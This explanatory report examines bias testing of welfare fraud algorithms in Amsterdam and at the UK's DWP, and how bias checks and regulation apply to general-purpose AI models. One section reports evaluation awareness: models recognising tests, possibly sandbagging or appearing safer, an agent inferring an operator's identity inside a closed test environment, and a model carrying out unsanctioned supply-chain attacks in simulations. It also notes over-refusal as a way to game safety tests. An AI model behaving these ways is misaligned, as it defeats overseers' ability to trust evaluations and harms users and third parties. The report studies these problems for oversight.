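Before testing the tool on live cases, the city completed a data protection assessment, the Dutch human rights assessment and several other reviews. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

Amsterdam first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud, and it saw no democratic control over the city's use of algorithms. It also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. By the council's figures,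 only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city dropped age and several other inputs but carried on. This dealt with the first objection but not the one about proportionality. The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. That may be true, but their objection about proportionality would have applied even if tests had shown that the tool was unbiased. Elected city councillors had even less say, because they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

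### Bias in the first model

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

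The city also checked its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants.

The city compared groups by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so groups should bear that burden equally. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, this share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. The gap was much wider among applicants with nothing to investigate. The model flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants in this category and 25.9% of the Dutch ones (the false positive rate), which made a wrongful flag about 70% more likely for non-Dutch applicants.

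The two measures differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate (about 40%, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants). If the city had cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, its own measure would have shown equality. But non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch ones. Dutch applicants fared worse on a third measure, the share of flags that were wrong (39.6%, compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants).

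### Reweighting

The city then reweighted the training records by nationality. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. When the city repeated the test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

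The gap between men and women remained, and the city did not try to correct it. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the difference. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a slight overstatement because a more accurate tool can narrow several gaps at once.

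Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The city still went ahead with the pilot.

### The live pilot

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

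The table shows which applicants each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model, in tests | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also showed that the tool failed to serve its main purpose. It mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The earlier tests had suggested the opposite on both points.

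Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because a much larger share of cases deserved an investigation in the training records than in real life. In a simplified example, half the training cases but only 7% of live applications deserve an investigation, the two sets are otherwise alike, and the scores are accurate probabilities for the training cases. A live application scoring 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation.

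The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality if the live applicants differed from the earlier ones, but the bias by sex also reversed, and the city had not reweighted by sex.

Chance may have contributed to the 22% gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and about 98 of the women. A tool that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. If the tool had wrongly flagged 160 men, with the same 22% gap, that probability would be about 4%. So the pilot gave the city good reason to worry about bias against women but did not prove it.

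The pilot's results were also harder to interpret because the tool replaced the caseworkers' screening for all incoming applications, so the city could not compare the two side by side. The city could have made that comparison by assigning applications at random to the tool or to caseworkers, as the Swedish breast screening trial did with its participants.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It reports that the final evaluation found that the tool seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the tool's performance is more convincing because they published the totals behind it, while the platform gives no figures. But their data also has flaws, because the city ran the tests for them on its own computers, to comply with privacy law, and could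 not fully reproduce its earlier results. "Inconclusive" may be the fairer description of the bias findings, since De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the tool. The elected council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

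The public record is still misleading. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. Both claims date from before the pilot, and the entry doesn't mention the pilot's results.

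### Did the checks work?

One reading is that the checks worked. The first test found a serious bias before it could affect anyone, and the pilot showed after some 1,600 applications that the tool performed poorly. Officials then stopped the project, although they had spent four years on it. By contrast, the childcare benefits scandal went on for six years.

But this reading overstates the value of the early checks. The assessments and expert approvals did not stop the project. The bias tests made the reweighted model look ready for use, and only the pilot showed that it wasn't.

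De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He told the reporters that the city had used everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government should judge what citizens will do from data on past behaviour. Amnesty International also opposes using AI for such decisions. Weerts argues that fairness measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination, because so much depends on how an organisation uses the tool and whether people can appeal. But she says in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university magazine Cursor, that whether governments should stop using such algorithms for fraud detection altogether is a difficult question. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has checked systems for government ministries, would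 allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

The pilot tested only one model, with a badly chosen threshold, on a fairly small sample, so it is weak evidence that nobody can build a fair tool of this kind. The Participation Council's point about proportionality is a stronger argument against scoring applicants, because it would apply even if Smart Check had passed every test.

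Stopping the tool did not make the process fair either, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the choice as "a bit like no decision". In a 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city planned to add random checks to the ones that staff start on suspicion, to see whether staff bias plays a role. Random checks would also have been useful before Smart Check, as a source of training records. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the investigation appeared.

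### The British model

DWP runs Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million of these in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimated that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of that.

A machine learning model scores the requests and refers risky ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The model dates from 2021–22 and was trained on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. DWP has also piloted models for four other kinds of fraud and error, such as undeclared partners and savings.

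DWP did not publish its bias tests at first. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained one analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The Public Accounts Committee, MPs who examine government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

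### What DWP measured

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers a full year of advance requests. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the employee declined the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as often as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
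| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only 58% as often.

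DWP treats a result as good if both figures move in the same direction, which is a weak test. The result for couples passes because both figures are below 1, even though the model referred couples nearly as often as single people and its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If 20% of referrals of single people were correct, fewer than 5% of referrals of couples would be.

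DWP used the range from 0.80 to 1.25, based on the four-fifths rule from US hiring, to decide which differences were large enough to matter. It therefore labelled the 0.86 for people aged 45 to 54 "not notable".

Amsterdam's measure would have made the model look much worse. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often per request. It therefore also referred more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals to an employee who then approved the advance. In Amsterdam, a 22% gap between women and men on this kind of measure helped to end the project. But the stakes were higher there because a flag could lead to a home visit.

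Age was the only protected characteristic DWP could test. Claimants can answer questions about ethnicity and other traits, but DWP required answers from at least 70% of the people the model referred, and too few had given them. DWP had figures on illness and couples but did not treat them as substitutes for disability and marriage. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported in April 2026 that Amnesty had told MPs DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

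### Why DWP kept the model

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep the model, but promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis.

One is that an employee always decides. DWP has a good safeguard here. It mixes risky requests with a control group and doesn't tell employees the score or that the model made the referral, so they can't simply defer to the computer, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment often did. However, the analysis counts every request they decline as a correct referral, so an employee who wrongly refuses an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate.

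DWP also found that referral caused little delay. Half of the people whom an employee approved after referral got their advance within a day of asking, while half of those whom no fraud check had stopped got it the same day. These figures don't show how long the slowest cases took, and they leave out people who were wrongly refused.

DWP found that the model was 2.9 times as good as random selection at identifying fraud. Most of the people it refers could still be honest. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, about 97% of the people referred are honest. If 7.5% are fraudulent, which matches the top of DWP's estimate of fraud by value, about 78% are honest. DWP did not publish the actual share.

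The direct savings have been small. According to a DWP letter to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote (2026), the model led to about 7,000 refusals over three years and directly prevented less than £5 million in fraud. DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud, but other controls changed as well.

### What DWP withheld

In December 2025 DWP published a separate transparency record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which explains the model's purpose and safeguards. DWP withholds the model's architecture, how many requests it handles, and almost everything about its training data, including whether that data is representative. It cites an exemption for information that could harm law enforcement. It is harder to see how fraudsters would use a description of how representative the data is, though they could exploit a list of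 warning signs. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The campaign group obtained internal analyses of the pilot models and reports that they also contain disparities.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed an inquiry into whether the model discriminated by nationality. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that classified information from DWP assured the watchdog that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. It still cited the July 2025 fairness assessment, in which the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Smart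 Check did not use nationality either, but its first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones.

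## Do the same checks work for general-purpose models?

Amsterdam's and DWP's models each did one job, so testers could count mistakes and identify whom they affected. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed job. One customer may use it to write software and another to screen job applicants. The benefits agency might stop ranking claims and instead rent such a model to summarise claimants' letters for its caseworkers. All three checks would still be possible, but the agency would learn less from each if someone applied it to the model alone.

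The firm that built the model cannot write the impact assessment, because the harm depends on what the agency does with the summaries. A summary that omits that a claimant is caring for a dying parent does much more harm if the caseworker doesn't also read the letter. The firm can foresee general dangers, such as summaries that stereotype people from certain countries, but it may have thousands of customers and know little about how most of them use the model. The agency therefore has to write the assessment, even though it knows little about the model.

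A general-purpose model's training data is too large for anyone to read. Reading 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) would take a person about 57,000 years at 250 words a minute, day and night. Web text also lacks the columns that made the fraud files reviewable, such as a "fraud" label to check and a field for the ethnicity of the people it describes.

Testers have a similar problem with inputs. A hiring tool receives job applications, so testers can collect a sample that resembles the real ones. But a chatbot accepts any text in any language, so no sample of questions can represent everything people might ask it.

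### China's sampling rules

China deals with the volume of data by sampling it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. A developer must sample each source, such as a website or a bought dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer must not use that source. The developer samples again after collection and then filters everything that remains.

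An appendix lists 31 risks that make content unacceptable, from inciting subversion of the state to infringing copyright, and another sets out how an assessor should test for them:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
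| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The developer draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discriminatory risks, and 20 on each of the other 14. The banks for the refusal tests must contain at least 500 questions each.

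A random sample of 4,000 documents is large enough to estimate the overall share of bad content, even in an enormous dataset. If the true share is 4%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points. But the sample will often miss rare material. Content that appears in one document out of 10,000 has only a 33% chance of appearing in the sample, even though a collection of 10 billion documents would contain a million such documents.

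The standard lists nine categories of discriminatory content: ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation, health, and a final category for any other discrimination. The list is broader than the six grounds in EU equality directives, since it includes occupation and regional origin. It doesn't name sexual orientation, though an assessor could include it under the final category.

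These are kinds of content, so an assessor looks for sentences that insult or demean a group. But in the benefits files, each record could be accurate and inoffensive while the file as a whole made one group look four times as fraudulent. Similarly, if a million harmless web stories about nurses all describe women, each story passes the check, but the model still learns to associate nursing with women. The output test can also miss bias, because a model that scored women's job applications lower than men's would pass as long as it never wrote anything sexist.

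The 90% pass rate also applies to all 31 risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, 450 concern discrimination, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 225 of them. The model can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. It could therefore fail every question about gender, or about 44% of all the discrimination questions if it answered everything else acceptably.

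The bank of questions that a model should answer has to include gender, age, occupation, health, ethnicity and belief, so a model that refuses every question on these subjects fails. This requirement is worth copying because a cautious developer could pass most safety tests by making its model refuse to discuss women, religion or disability at all, which would make the model less useful to the people the tests are meant to protect.

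### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, including the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour.

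A provider states which types of data it used, how much of each, and in which languages. It names the large public datasets it used and the top 10% of website domains by volume of content taken. (Small firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.) The provider also says whether it used its customers' data or the output of other AI models, and how it removed illegal content. It has to name private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.

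Much of the form is deliberately vague, to protect trade secrets. The middle of the three size ranges for text runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two providers can tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other. The form also does not require providers to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, which affect what a model learns at least as much as the list of sources does.

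The Commission hopes that firms building products on a model will use the summary to assess how diverse the data is and take measures against discrimination, but the form requires little of the information they would need. Providers describe the "national/regional or demographic specificities" of the data only where the information is relevant, practicable to provide and "readily available", so a provider that never examined how its data portrays disabled people has nothing to report on the subject. The form does not require providers to search for skewed associations or stereotypes, or to explain what they did about them.

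The training-data summary is more useful to copyright holders and people whose personal data appears online. A newspaper can learn from it that a developer copied its website, and a researcher can see that a model was trained on very little Polish. The benefits agency might reasonably take the lack of Polish as a reason to test how the model handles letters from Polish speakers. Like a datasheet, the summary can help someone decide where to start a bias review.

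Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary of their training data, and older models need one by 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether providers filled in the summary form correctly, but not which individual works they used for training.

### Testing the finished application

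A general-purpose model has no natural sample of inputs, so testers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on general topics such as mathematics or toxic language. The finished application also includes instructions, filters, a database to search and staff who read the output, any of which can cause or prevent a failure. Because the application has a purpose, testers can again ask what counts as a mistake.

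Singapore ran the largest public exercise to test such applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had built or used an application with 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Almost all the applications were already in use. They included an airport's chatbot, a bank's email writer and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports.

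Each organisation chose the risks it cared about most. Testers examined inaccuracy in 15 of the 17 applications and unfair bias in five, perhaps because many applications only summarised or searched documents for staff. Such tools can still treat groups unequally, as the benefits agency's letter summariser did.

Standard benchmarks were of little use because none covers what a particular hospital or bank needs. Most testers wrote their own questions or used a language model to generate unusual cases, and 13 of the 17 teams had trouble getting suitable test data. Most used another language model to mark the answers and had human experts check its marking.

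The hospital's case shows how looking inside an application can help testers. Its tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up care. A general score for summary quality might give every fact equal weight, so a summary could score well even if it gave the wrong number of polyps. That error would make it useless to the doctor. The testing firm Softserve therefore also compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then used ordinary code to apply the official medical guideline to those facts. If the recommendation is wrong, the hospital can tell whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

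Most of the tests used only a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work in all. A test of 300 cases has a 74% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs in 0.01% of uses. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would reveal such a failure only 63% of the time.

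The pilot's organisers agreed not to see the results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. The report is therefore evidence about how to test applications, but not about whether the 17 applications worked well or how many of them should have been in use.

### Singapore's guidance on bias

IMDA used the pilot to write voluntary guidance. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. Version 1.0, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added bias in decision-making as a fifth. The kit recommends ready-made benchmarks for several risks but none for bias, because each use needs its own definition of fairness and of a correct outcome.

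IMDA offers two methods instead. Parity testing compares results between groups, using the same selection and error rates as for a hiring tool. In perturbation testing, testers change one detail that should not matter and see whether the result changes. This requires no record of who was qualified. The benefits agency could replace "Emily" with "Fatima" in a letter and compare the two summaries. IMDA also suggests changing indirect clues, such as a mention of pregnancy, and combinations of traits. Even if the decision stays the same, testers should read the explanation, which may now contain a stereotype.

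The guidance includes a case from the pilot. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a tool that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. Its tester, Asenion, made up candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers, and judged the scores by the four-fifths rule.

That threshold is far too lenient here. The rule allows a gap between real groups because real applicants differ in their qualifications, but these candidates differed only in sex and race. If 50 of 100 candidates passed as men and 41 of the same 100 passed as women, the ratio would be 0.82 and the tool would meet the rule, even though at least nine candidates passed as men but failed as women. The test also cannot detect a tool that marks down the phrasing of people who speak English as a second language, because every candidate used the same words.

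Perturbation tests of language models need a baseline as well, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If 5% of the summaries from the agency's application change in an important way when staff run the same letters twice, a 6% rate after swapping the names may be mostly noise.

### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score usually hides this kind of variation. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models six times.

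The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right when given four tries at each of the four variants in a family. The top five averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Small gaps between models widened on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

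Some decline is expected when a model must be right every time. If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than that because its errors clustered on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

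The exam is deliberately hard for models because it includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. Of the wrong answers, 73% were mistakes in reading images. The figures therefore do not predict how often a model will misread a letter. Individual volunteers correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each family, which was less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody tested whether those volunteers would be right 16 times in a row.

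Scores also depended on the model's settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of the families entirely right when the researchers let it reason at length, and 63.1% at its low setting. The headline score does not describe how the model performs for a deployer that chooses the low setting to save money.

None of the questions concerns discrimination, but anyone testing for it has reason to use the same method. A test that asks a model each question only once can miss unequal treatment that appears in one answer out of 20. An agency that uses the model to handle thousands of letters a week will encounter such treatment every day.

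### What developers publish

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and how it was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) covers discrimination with BBQ, a benchmark that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi with an app, and the model has to say which of them is uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it's unknown. In another version, the text makes the answer clear, and the model should give that answer whether or not it fits the stereotype.

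With web search, GPT-5's reasoning version answered 95% of the unclear questions and 85% of the clear ones correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had scored 94% and 93%. The newer model was about as good at avoiding unfounded guesses, but worse at giving answers that the text plainly stated.

These figures don't show the direction of the mistakes. When the model guessed in the remaining 5% of unclear cases, it may have blamed the grandfather every time or half the time, and only the first would be a bias against old people. Parrish and colleagues designed a separate score for this, but the card does not include it. The benchmark is also in English and uses stereotypes from the United States. Its questions have been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on them.

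A good result on a simple test may not carry over to real work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models as recruiters. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove differences by race and sex. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. An employer that relied on the simple test would have missed this bias.

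### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early case in which Claude 3 Opus, while searching a text for information, found a statement that didn't belong there and remarked that someone was probably testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes two ways a model that recognises a test can mislead testers: it may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

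In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research given the chance. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both models could tell test scenarios from real use when researchers asked them directly. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected one.

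One response is to make tests more realistic. The institute designed this one to imitate a coding assistant working inside an AI company. But small clues can still show a model that it is being tested. In another experiment that month, AISI put an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, in a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

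Good results are hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If a later model attacked less often in the same simulations but remarked more often that it was in a test, it might be safer or just better at recognizing tests.

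There is less evidence on whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts tests for discrimination. A question about a grandfather and a taxi app looks like a test, and a model could easily have learned to answer such questions carefully. The recruitment experiment fits this explanation, but the added details may simply have shifted the model's attention. Testers can reduce the risk by using real applications or letters with the names changed. This also tests the behaviour the deployer needs to know about.

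### What governments test before release

Governments test the most capable models, often before the public can use them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested models since November 2023 in areas it describes as critical to national security and public safety. These areas include computer hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and whether people can keep control of a model. The institute has also studied how well chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters.

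Discrimination is not a priority for AISI. The institute listed nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions discrimination or bias against a group of people, though individual reports may touch on it.

In June 2026 the United States government called for a voluntary framework for testing leading models before release. The American and British institutes had already jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. AISI lists only one joint assessment from 2026, which concerns hacking and covers the Chinese model Kimi K3.

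The EU relies on developers to do the testing. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable ones. Developers that sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final list omits it. Signatories must still look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could, but need not, conclude that discrimination belongs in its assessment.

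There are good reasons for these priorities. Security agencies have secret knowledge about weapons that private testers lack, and a model that helps someone make a pathogen could do irreversible harm on the day it is released. Whether a model discriminates depends much more on how it is used, and the employer or agency using it is better placed to find out.

But if only deployers check for discrimination, they may miss bias that comes from a model they share. If hundreds of employers build their recruitment tools on the same model, and it undervalues people with gaps in their careers, all of them may turn down an applicant who has raised children. Each employer sees only its own applicants, who may be too few to reveal the pattern. A government institute could test the model once, on realistic applications for many kinds of job, and publish the results for every employer to use.

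Singapore's IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had people from nine Asian countries try to draw stereotypes out of several language models, in English and their own languages. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the exercise in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* as a way to find out whether safeguards work across the region's languages and cultures. Like the Chinese standard, the exercise covered what models write about groups, so an employer would still have to test how its own tool treats applicants.

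## How do national regimes differ in what they require?

An employer in Toronto can start using an AI hiring tool without an impact assessment, a system evaluation or a training-data bias review, because Canada's directive binds only federal departments. An employer in Los Angeles may have to write an impact assessment. An employer in Munich can leave most of the work to the tool's provider, who will have to do it from December 2027.

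The table sets out the main rules adopted by December 2026. It leaves out general discrimination law, which applies in most of these places whether or not anyone checks the software.

| Jurisdiction and main rules | Binding? | Sector | Trigger | Checks required | Who checks | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Both | Listed high-risk uses, and AI in regulated products | Data review and testing by providers, impact assessment by some deployers | Mostly the provider; an outside body for many products and some biometric systems | Entry in an EU database | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most high-risk duties |
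| US federal government: budget office memo M-25-21 | Yes, for agencies | Public | "High-impact" uses | Impact assessment (including data quality) and testing | Agency staff who did not build the system | List of AI uses | No fine, but the agency must stop using the system |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Yes, from January 2027 | Private | Tool materially influences an important decision | None | Nobody | Notices to the people affected | Up to $20,000 per violation |
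| California: privacy regulations | Yes; existing uses by the end of 2027 | Private | Tool replaces human judgement in an important decision | Impact assessment | The business | None, but the regulator gets a summary | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, for departments | Public | Tool assists or makes a decision about someone's rights or interests | Impact assessment, bias tests of data and system | The department, plus outside experts from Level II | Assessment and a summary of the peer review | No fine |
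| UK: data protection law and government guidance | Only in part | Both | High-risk use of personal data | Data protection assessment | The organisation | Central government publishes records of its tools | Up to £8.7 million or 2% of turnover |
| Australia: policy on government AI | Yes, for most federal agencies | Public | Uses that meet risk criteria | Impact assessment, with questions on data and testing | The agency | General statement by each agency | No fine |
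| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes, but with fines mostly suspended | Both | "High-impact" uses in listed areas | Risk management; impact assessment only as an effort | The provider | No duty to publish the assessment | Up to 30 million won (about US$21,000) |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act and guidelines | Not for firms | Both | None for firms | None for firms | The organisation | Optional | None |
| Singapore: AI Verify and testing guidance | No | Both | The organisation chooses | None; guidance on testing | The organisation or a hired tester | Optional | None |
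| China: generative AI rules and personal data law | Yes | Mostly private | Public generative AI services; automated decisions using personal data | Data and output tests for the former, impact assessment for the latter | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator for generative AI | List of registered services | Suspension, or up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under data law |

### What each kind of rule reaches

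The EU regulates AI roughly as it regulates lifts and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. One assessment covers every customer, but the provider has to carry it out without knowing how each customer will use the system.

Canada, Australia and the US federal government have mainly written rules for their own departments. A budget office or cabinet committee can issue such rules without new legislation, which helps explain how Canada had its directive five years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The rules cover systems that people can't avoid, such as those for benefits and immigration, but don't apply to private employers. A new government can also withdraw them by memo.

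Colorado and California use consumer and privacy law, so they mainly protect people from businesses. The fraud-ranking tool would probably fall outside both states' rules, because California's privacy law covers companies and not state agencies, and Colorado's new law exempts certain uses for fraud prevention.

Singapore and Japan rely on voluntary checks, as the UK largely does for private firms. Their governments supply guidance and testing tools, which lower the cost of starting to test. But the firms that volunteer are likely to be those that expect a good result, and careless providers can choose not to take part.

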